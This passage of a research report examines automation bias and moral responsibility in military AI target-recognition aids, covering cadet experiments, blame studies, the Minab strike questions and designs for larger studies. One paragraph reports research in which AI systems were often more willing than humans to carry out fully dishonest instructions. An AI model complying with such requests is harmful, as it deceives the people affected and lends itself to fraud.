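F is large when the average change is large relative to its variation between people, so a small drop can produce a high F if most people show it. Participants fairly consistently felt a little less responsible with the AI, but they still rated themselves near the "fully responsible" end of the scale.

The gap in 2023 was much larger, about 25 points between the zone alone and the recommendation (partial eta squared 0.36 across the three blocks). The timing of the ratings could partly explain why. A cadet who gives one rating after 45 decisions may be judging the whole arrangement, whereas someone who has just pressed the attack button is judging that one act.

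If software supplied part of the reasoning, a person who claims slightly less of the credit or blame may be describing the situation accurately, so a lower rating isn't necessarily a bad sign. Participants rated themselves both with and without help, so some could have guessed what the researchers expected. Nobody received the same recommendation from a human colleague, so the drop could come from having an adviser of any kind.

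### Whether the feeling changes decisions

The Belgian experiments give little support to the other half of the moral-buffer argument. In 2023, the level of help had no significant effect on how often the cadets attacked (p = 0.07). They made the choice with the lowest expected allied losses in 94.1 per cent of cases with the zone alone, 92.6 per cent with the risk scale and 95.8 per cent with the recommendation, and only the last two figures differed significantly from each other. The cadets felt least responsible when they had the recommendation, although their decisions were then slightly better by that standard.

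The 2025 experiment tested whether time pressure would make people rely more on the AI. Salatino and colleagues report only one significant effect on attacks, that of the type of situation. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 60 per cent of the morally difficult ones and 2 per cent of those where they should have held fire. Responsibility ratings were lower under time pressure. Salatino and colleagues take this as support for the idea that pressure leads to over-reliance, but these ratings don't measure reliance.

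These samples are small, so a moderate change in behaviour could have gone undetected. The 2023 experiment also recommended the choice with the lower expected losses in every combination but one, where the two choices were equal. A moral buffer would do the most harm if an aid wrongly recommended an attack and a person who felt insulated from responsibility allowed it, but the cadets in that experiment never received such a recommendation.

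Civilian experiments provide more evidence that involving a machine changes behaviour. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people dividing money could choose to involve an AI in the decision, and those who did gave significantly less to the other person. Prosocial participants were more likely to involve the AI, which makes it less convincing that those who involved it were stingier to begin with. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes research in which people requested dishonest behaviour from AI systems, which were often more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

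In both cases people handed over some of the work. A gunner using a vision aid still pulls the trigger himself and gains nothing personally from a wrongful shot, so it is hard to say how much of this effect would apply to him.

### Timing a key press to measure agency

Officers' ratings of their own responsibility may reflect how responsible they know they ought to feel. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) explains that the same interval between a movement and its result seems shorter to people when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding.

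In the 2023 Belgian experiment, the cadets pressed a key to confirm each decision and heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later. They then estimated the delay. The average true delay was 500 milliseconds, so

binding = 500 ms − average estimated delay

A cadet who estimated 380 milliseconds on average would score 120, and a higher score counts as a stronger sense of agency.

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes an earlier experiment in which automation did affect this measure. Berberian's participants changed an aircraft's course to avoid a conflict, with automation doing varying amounts of the work of choosing, entering and engaging the new heading. The more the automation did, the longer the interval seemed to them. The Belgian cadets' responsibility ratings fell sharply as the level of help rose, but their binding did not change significantly (p = 0.495). One plausible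 reason is that they always made and confirmed the choice themselves. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a small-to-medium effect, so a smaller one remains possible.

Another result should make readers cautious about the measure. The researchers expected binding to be strongest in the morally difficult decisions, but it was weakest there, at 119 milliseconds compared with 147 when an attack put no allies at risk. Either the cadets felt less in control when lives depended on their choice, or something else affected their estimates, such as the time they took to decide, which was about twice as long for the difficult decisions.

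Critics doubt that binding and stated responsibility measure the same thing. Salatino and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two diverged, and suggest that a rating reflects a considered judgement about context while binding depends on different processes. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* distinguishes the sense of agency, which concerns authorship of an act, from the feeling of responsibility, which concerns its outcome. In that research, people who gave commands and people who only passed them on differed in how responsible they felt, but their interval estimates did not detectably differ. Without a group who carried out the act directly, the researchers couldn't tell whether agency was equally high or equally low in both roles.

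Binding may also reflect how strongly people connect an action with its effect. A person whose software performs most of the task could correctly judge that connection to be weaker and still care just as much about who gets hurt.

Human orders have a similar effect to automation. *Only giving orders* reports that participants estimated longer intervals when they acted on another participant's orders than when they chose freely. A gunner whose sergeant tells him to fire might therefore lose some sense of agency even when no software is involved. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, junior cadets and civilian students differed in their interval estimates overall and in how much acting under orders changed them, so results from civilians may not hold for soldiers.

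The Australian experiments didn't measure how responsible participants felt, though the researchers did ask about their confidence and the labels. The many cadets who fired at the figure with the camera never learned of their mistake and faced no consequences for it. The labels had no significant effect on the cadets' decisions but may still have changed their sense of responsibility, since the Belgian cadets' ratings fell without a significant change in how often they attacked. It is also unknown whether the Australian cadets would have looked more closely at the camera, or at the label, if they had expected to justify each shot to a superior.

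### Whom other people blame

Members of the public seem to blame someone when an autonomous system causes harm, even though philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap argue that there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes an experiment in which people in the United States, Japan and Germany judged military scenarios. On average, they rated the responsibility of a human-robot team well above the midpoint of the scale, and this rating did not differ significantly from the one they gave a team of two humans. They also held AI systems morally responsible.

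The lack of a significant difference in blame between the teams gives an army little reason to expect that software will shield it from public anger. But this is another null result, so it doesn't establish that the teams were blamed equally. It also doesn't settle what happens to the operator. If two teams receive the same total blame but people assign some of one team's share to the robot, the robot's human teammate may still be blamed less than a human who worked with another human.

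The literature review in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study of a dilemma in which a drone strike would stop a terrorist attack but risk a child's life. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it. They blamed an autonomous drone about as much for cancelling as for launching, and the same was true of an AI agent.

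If soldiers expect that reaction, they have a reason to fire when in doubt. A vision aid could strengthen that reason, because a gunner who wrongly overrules a "rifle" label has the label as evidence against him, while one who follows a wrong label can cite it in his defence. This is conjecture, since the drone study compared a person with machines that replaced him, not people with and without an aid. Studies of car accidents don't provide a general rule either. The same review cites one in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged a crash caused by automation more harshly.

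The Israeli experiments on approving strikes asked participants what they would authorise but not whom they would blame afterwards. None of these surveys ran a direct test, which would present the same gunner making the same mistake with a wrong label, a correct label or no label.

### What investigators can reconstruct

Expecting to answer for accuracy can restrain operators only if they believe that somebody could later find out how they decided. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Its official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research organisations. Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI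 military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

A record of approval is also poor evidence of how a strike was decided. It identifies the person who authorised the strike, but not what that person had looked at or whether the software had first drawn attention to the target. The witnesses' warnings don't establish how often approvals are superficial, but they show why a list of approvals wouldn't reveal this.

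Asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Hehir (2026) in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. The article is an opinion piece that argues for binding rules, and it doesn't say which records officials searched. If the account is right, nobody can find out whether operators in those strikes relied too much on the software or overruled it.

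Newer systems could make this easier or harder. Lyngaas reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven identifying potential targets and moving them into a workflow for military leaders, which had previously taken eight or nine systems. A single platform could keep one complete log, but it could also mix detections, intelligence reports and human notes so thoroughly that a commander no longer knows which came from software.

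On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed, and other reports give a total of at least 175 dead, most of them children. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), the New York Times reported in March that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible, having hit the school through a targeting mistake while striking an adjacent Iranian base. The school building had once been part of that base.

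More than 120 Democrats in the House then asked Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. The head of US Central Command, Brad Cooper, had confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data in the war. AI may therefore have contributed to the strike, but his statement doesn't show that it did. A US senator quoted in Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* said there was "no reason to believe" AI had been involved in any targeting, but that she needed to know for a fact. Her statement about the war as a whole is hard to reconcile with CNN's sources, who told Lyngaas that AI tools had flagged potential targets. Neither she nor the House Democrats had evidence about what happened at Minab.

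In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still proposing questions in *Questions for Congress* for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and civilian protection. AI's part in the Minab strike has not been established.

The known facts fit several different failures. An analyst working without AI might have used an old map. Software might have drawn on an outdated database and listed the school as part of the base, in which case an officer without newer information could not have caught the error. Or the officer might have had a recent picture of a school playground on the screen and approved the target because the software had nominated it. Only the last would be automation bias, and Hegseth's answer that humans make the decisions is compatible with all three.

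## What a larger study would have to measure

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues end their paper by recommending that future experiments use longer sessions, with the clips joined together so that participants have to keep concentrating. The scenes would be darker and busier, and some people in them would behave suspiciously without being plainly hostile. Participants would have less time to decide and would be told more about the possible consequences of a mistake. The labels would be correct about 80 per cent of the time, with random errors, and the screen might show the software's confidence level.

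Most of these changes remove a reason the cadets may have had for ignoring the labels. If participants still ignored a useful label when they had two seconds to judge a dark picture, clear footage and slow clips could no longer explain the lack of deference. But if researchers made all the changes at once and participants followed the labels, nobody would know which change was responsible. The experiment would therefore have to vary at least visibility, time limit and label accuracy separately.

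The researchers don't say how many participants such an experiment needs or how small an effect would still matter. They don't ask for separate counts of wrongful shots and missed threats. They also don't propose testing whether participants would treat a human colleague's labels differently, or what participants do when the software misses a weapon.

### Results that would count against each view

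| Comparison | If operators defer | If the aid improves judgement | If operators set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera labelled "rifle", against no label | Many more wrongful shots | Few more wrongful shots | No meaningful change |
| Camera labelled "camera", against no label | Fewer wrongful shots | Fewer wrongful shots | No meaningful change |
| Rifle without a box while the aid is on, against the aid switched off | Many more missed threats | Few more missed threats | No meaningful change |
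| All decisions, with labels as accurate as in the field | Better or worse, depending on the aid | Better | No meaningful change |

A larger study would have to test operators with wrong labels and missing boxes to distinguish deference from improved judgement. Correct labels aren't enough, because people who follow every label also follow the correct ones. If operators' errors clearly changed in either case, that would refute the view that they disregard the aid. To support that view, researchers would need an equivalence test, since another non-significant result would not settle the dispute.

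A larger study should tell some participants that the labels come from software and others that they come from a colleague watching the same feed. If both groups follow wrong labels equally often, an army couldn't solve the problem by replacing the software with a person.

### What to record at each decision

Participants could watch part of a clip without a label, say whether they would shoot, then see the label and decide again. This would show how many people each label moved to the right decision and how many it moved to the wrong one, which an average would not show. Because people may be slow to abandon an answer they have just given, half the participants should see the label from the start. For some clips, participants should also make a second decision without any advice. Kahn and colleagues gave participants no chance to revise in rounds without advice, so their data don't show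 how often people change their minds unprompted.

The Australian set-up offers a less intrusive measure, because the computer could record the path of the crosshair. If the crosshair moves towards the figure before the label appears and away from it afterwards, the participant has probably reconsidered.

To measure omission errors, researchers must make sure participants know that the aid is on. The Australian briefing told cadets that labels might be absent, so a clip without one could mean that the software had found nothing or that it wasn't running. A "detection on" light would show which. Researchers could then show the same unboxed rifle with the light on and off, and count how many more threats participants miss when it is on. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't measure omission errors. Some clips should also include an unboxed gunman or child near the boxed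 figure, to test whether the box draws attention away from them.

Response times give a rough idea of whether people check the labels. If participants decide faster with labels and catch fewer of the wrong ones, they have probably stopped checking. A slow decision is harder to interpret, because it could come from careful checking or confusion. An eye tracker would help by recording where participants look.

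| | Looked at the object after the label appeared | Didn't look at it again |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong label | Believed the label over the picture, or didn't take the picture in | Didn't check |
| Rejected a wrong label | Probably caught the error by checking | Had already decided, or distrusted the aid |

Gaze alone can't show whether someone who looked at the camera recognised it. After a few clips, researchers could ask participants to describe the object or pick it out from several pictures.

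The cadets could only agree, disagree or neither agree nor disagree that they had decided correctly. Asking how sure they were as a percentage would be more useful, because researchers could compare the answers with accuracy. Participants who say they are 90 per cent sure but are right 60 per cent of the time are overconfident. Asking before the label appears would also test whether people ignore labels because they trust their own judgement. If so, people who are 95 per cent sure should reject most labels that contradict them, and people who are 55 per cent sure should accept many. If unsure people reject useful labels too, there must be another reason, perhaps distrust of the software.

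Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest measuring guilt and shame, and raising the stakes to find out whether people shift blame onto the aid. After a sample of their decisions, participants could also rate how responsible they feel, as the Belgian cadets did. Lower ratings alone wouldn't show that the aid does harm, so researchers would also have to check whether participants take more wrongful shots when they use it.

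Finally, participants could explain some of their shots, first from memory and then while watching the replay. Assessors who didn't know which label a participant had seen would judge whether the footage supported the explanation. If participants more often described a trigger on the camera when it was labelled "rifle", the label would have changed what they believed they saw, as well as what they did.

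Two hundred clips of 20 seconds take 67 minutes to watch. Asking all these questions after every clip, at 15 seconds per clip, would add another 50 minutes. Asking them after a random fifth of the clips would add only 10.

### What to vary

Labels that are right 80 per cent of the time would be far more useful than the Australian ones, but participants would still see the software fail on about one clip in five. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. At least one group should therefore have labels that are right 95 per cent of the time. If this group caught the same share of wrong labels as the 80 per cent group, that would be evidence against the argument that reliable aids discourage checking.

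A larger study could vary visibility and time limits from clip to clip. It should vary label accuracy, stated reliability, explanations and accountability between participants, because people who have learned something about the software, or know that a superior will question them, can't forget it when the next clip starts.

Researchers could test the effect of stating an aid's reliability by telling one group the true figure, giving another a general warning and telling a third nothing. If people can use an aid well, those told that it is 95 per cent reliable should overrule it less often than those told that it is 80 per cent reliable. An explanation, such as the software's confidence score or an enlarged picture of the object, would improve judgement if people accepted more correct labels without accepting more wrong ones. If they accepted more of both, it would mainly have made the software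 more persuasive.

To test the effect of accountability, half the participants would expect to justify a random selection of their decisions to a superior. Earlier experiments suggest that they should answer for accuracy rather than speed. If they then followed fewer wrong labels than the other participants, this would undermine the claim that armies can do little about deference. The superior should also question decisions to hold fire, because participants might otherwise avoid criticism by rarely shooting.

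### How many decisions and people

Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracy rates in two conditions. The number of decisions needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level (z = 1.96) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (z = 0.84), a study would need about 1,020 decisions per condition to detect a rise from 77 to 82 per cent. The Australian experiments had about 216 per label condition with clear footage. Detecting a rise half as large, from 77 to 79.5 per cent, would take about 4,270 per condition.

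Wrong labels are rare in a realistic experiment. The table shows how many people it would take to get 1,020 decisions about wrong labels if each person judged 200 labelled clips.

| Labels right | Wrong labels per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 26 |
| 95% | 10 | 102 |
| 99% | 2 | 510 |

The aids most likely to lull people into not checking therefore need the largest studies. The requirement of 1,020 wrong labels is somewhat cautious. If labels are right 95 per cent of the time, there would be so many decisions about correct labels that 58 people could be enough to compare average accuracy. But researchers need to know whether wrong labels cause wrongful shots or missed threats. Each person's ten wrong labels would include only about five of each kind, so about 100 people is a sensible minimum.

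Even that number holds only if people are fairly similar. If a 5-point gap comes entirely from one participant in 20 who follows every label, a test with 100 people that allowed for these differences would detect it only about half the time, because the number of followers in the sample would vary by chance. Researchers could learn more from individual records. Someone who is right 77 per cent of the time unaided would almost never get ten out of ten wrong by chance, so each follower would be easy to identify. If researchers found five among 100 participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of followers would run from about 2 to 11 per cent.

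Comparisons between people, such as the one for accountability, need larger samples. Decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so 12 decisions from one cadet contain less information than one decision from each of 12 cadets. If m is the number of decisions per person and r is the correlation between them, the number of decisions must grow by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

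If each person makes 12 decisions and the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.1, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 2.1, to about 2,140 per group, or roughly 180 people. Showing each person more clips would reduce the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because the factor rises with the number of decisions per person.

| Decisions per person | Design effect | People per group |
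|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.1 | 179 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 121 |
| 200 | 20.9 | 107 |

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that the Australian researchers could check against their own data. If accountability matters mainly when labels are wrong, only the ten wrong labels shown to each person count, and each group needs about 194 people, or 388 in total. The Australian experiments had 81 people and the West Point study had 236.

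Researchers can study several factors in the same sample. If they assign explanations and accountability independently, each to half the participants, they can use the whole sample to measure the effect of either one. To test whether explanations work better when people are accountable, they need about four times as many participants to detect a difference of the same size.

If the true effect is zero and accuracy is 77 per cent, a study needs about 1,210 decisions per condition for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the effect is smaller than an equivalence limit of 5 percentage points in either direction. A limit of 2 points would require about 7,600. Researchers should preregister the limit, meaning that they publish it with their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that they can't choose one to suit the result. Wrongful shots and missed threats need separate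 limits, which may differ because an army might accept a slightly larger increase in one than in the other.

### Changes over repeated use

An average over 200 clips could hide the change in a participant who starts out sceptical and gradually stops checking. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that would reveal this change by having people start and stop using the aid at different times. The simplest version has four groups.

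| Group | First 100 clips | Last 100 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Labels | Labels |
| Never | No labels | No labels |
| Late start | No labels | Labels |
| Early stop | Labels | No labels |

Comparing accuracy over the last 100 clips gives four effects:

- total effect = always − never
- immediate effect = late start − never
- habituation effect = always − late start
- skilling effect = early stop − never

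The skilling effect is the change in users' judgement that remains when they no longer have the aid. If it is negative, they have become worse at judging for themselves, which would matter to a gunner whose software fails during an operation.

People who start late also get used to the labels, so only their first few labelled clips measure the immediate effect properly. Wang and Baiocchi's full design handles this by dividing the session into more blocks, with some people starting or stopping at each one, so five blocks would require ten groups.

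A negative habituation effect could mean that people had come to defer to the labels and followed more of the wrong ones, or had come to distrust them and followed fewer of the correct ones. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which, but separate results for correct and wrong labels would answer the question more directly.

Mixing labelled and unlabelled clips at random, as the Australian researchers did, is cheaper, but the resulting bias can be large. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the aid more often the more they have used it. Let s be the share of clips with labels, a the accuracy of the labels, and b the eventual rise in agreement when people use the aid constantly. In a long experiment, the error in the estimated effect on accuracy approaches

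error = −(1 − s) × (2a − 1) × b

With labels on half the clips, 95 per cent accuracy and an eventual rise of 20 points, the experiment would underestimate the aid's benefit by 9 points. The model is deliberately simple, but an error that large would obscure the effects researchers are looking for.

The staggered design also needs many participants. Under the same assumptions as before, detecting a 5-point difference between two of the four groups takes about 112 people per group, or 448 in total. Half of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 decision-makers or fewer, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. In their simulations of growing automation bias, the staggered design needed at least about 175 people to estimate the total effect more accurately than random mixing when habituation was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. A small study meant mainly to measure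 the total effect may do better to give each person labels throughout or not at all.

### Testing whole teams

Unlike a lone gunner's shot, a planned strike involves several people, any of whom might catch a wrong label. Researchers could give a team a scene in which the software has labelled a bus as a troop carrier, and record who notices the error and when. The first member's deference to the software would matter less than experiments on individuals suggest if later members usually caught the error, and more if they assumed that someone else had checked.

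Kahn and colleagues also recommend team experiments for a different reason, which is that standing procedures might require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. If so, the senior officers who wrote the procedures are at fault. Researchers could give some teams a rule that analysts must record what they see in the picture before seeing the label, and other teams a rule that they should accept labels above a certain confidence score. If error rates depended mostly on the rule, training individuals to be sceptical would achieve little.

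*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that people's readiness to follow an algorithm depends partly on how an experiment presents it, and is not a fixed trait. Team members also influence each other, so researchers have to assign whole teams to a condition. In such cases, experimenters often randomise at two levels, first choosing what share of each group's cases will receive help and then choosing the cases. For example, some teams could have labels in a fifth of their scenes and others in four fifths. Comparing unlabelled scenes from the two sets of teams would show whether frequent help changes how people work without it.

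If each team makes one joint decision per scene, the team counts as one participant. Detecting a rise from 77 to 82 per cent with 12 scenes would take about 179 teams of four, or 716 people, per condition. Team experiments are more practical for large effects. If a new procedure raised the share of wrong labels that teams caught from 50 to 70 per cent, about 16 teams per condition could be enough to detect it.

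### Realism, control and consent

The Australian scenes were simple, which kept out other influences but made the scenes less realistic. Lai and colleagues, who reviewed over 100 studies of people making decisions with AI, describe the same trade-off in artificial tasks, which let researchers control such influences but may produce results that don't apply to real decisions.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend using each role player only once, but a fair comparison needs the same person to make the same movement with a rifle and with a camera. Researchers could avoid some of this conflict by filming both versions and showing each participant only one. They could also rotate the labels so that each clip has a wrong label for about five in every 100 participants, which would keep the wrong labels from falling mainly on the hardest clips.

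Rotating labels is the right way to measure reliance, but real detectors make more mistakes on difficult pictures. If the software fails on the same blurred images that the gunner misreads, the gunner will catch fewer of its mistakes than an experiment with random errors suggests. A second experiment should use a real detector's actual mistakes. It would give a better estimate of how many people are likely to die, but less evidence about the causes.

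A realistic study would also need more experienced participants. Kahn and colleagues call for similar studies of non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and mid- and late-career officers. If experienced operators relied on labels much more or much less than cadets, results from military academies would be a poor guide to behaviour in the field.

Higher stakes raise ethical problems. Researchers can't let participants believe that they are killing real people, and vivid pictures of victims may distress participants without making the decision feel real. A defence ethics committee approved the Australian experiments, and training staff supported participants throughout. A study that aimed to provoke guilt would need at least these safeguards, plus screening beforehand and a careful explanation afterwards. Researchers who exaggerated the software's reliability would also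 have to correct that impression before participants used a real aid.

Accountability is also hard to test fairly. A cadet may not feel free to refuse a study in which a superior takes part, and may fear that a poor performance will affect promotion. An officer from outside the cadet's chain of command could ask the questions, and the results could stay out of personnel files. These safeguards make the study fairer but reduce the pressure it is supposed to create, so a null result would be weak evidence about operators who face a real inquiry.

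### Exercises and operational logs

Military exercises offer trained crews, real equipment and long hours. The organisers also know who was armed, which analysts of a real strike may never learn. Wang and Baiocchi describe running the software in a silent mode, which records what it would have recommended without showing the user. During an exercise, some crews could see the software's labels while others worked with it in silent mode. Researchers could then compare the two groups' decisions when the software was wrong. Exercises usually involve few crews, so they are better suited to finding large effects than to ruling out small ones.

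Operational logs would cover far more decisions than laboratory experiments. A useful log would store the original video, every box the system drew, each box's score and when it appeared, what the operator did next, and any later finding about the target. Researchers could then measure how often a fielded system's labels were right and how often people overruled them, which they can't establish in a laboratory. In Hehir's account of the 2024 strikes in Iraq, the Pentagon couldn't determine whether AI had played a part, which suggests that investigators can't count on having such records.

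Even with complete logs, investigators seldom learn whether a person the gunner spared was a real threat. They may examine a building after an attack, so wrongful shots are easier to count than missed threats. Operators may also use the software more on difficult scenes, which would make it look harmful even if it helped. Showing operators deliberately wrong labels in combat would be indefensible, but an army that has to introduce the software gradually could choose at random which units receive it first and compare them with the units still waiting.

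A study could also compare objects that score just above and just below the threshold for displaying a box, without any change to operations. Suppose the software shows a "rifle" box when the score reaches 0.50. An object that scores 0.51 gets a box and one that scores 0.49 doesn't, although the two are about equally likely to be rifles. If operators fired at 40 per cent of objects just above the threshold and 30 per cent of those just below it, the box would probably account for most of the difference. This comparison is possible only if the log includes the scores of objects that never received a box. It also measures the effect only for borderline objects, and an operator might treat a box with a score of 0.99 quite differently.
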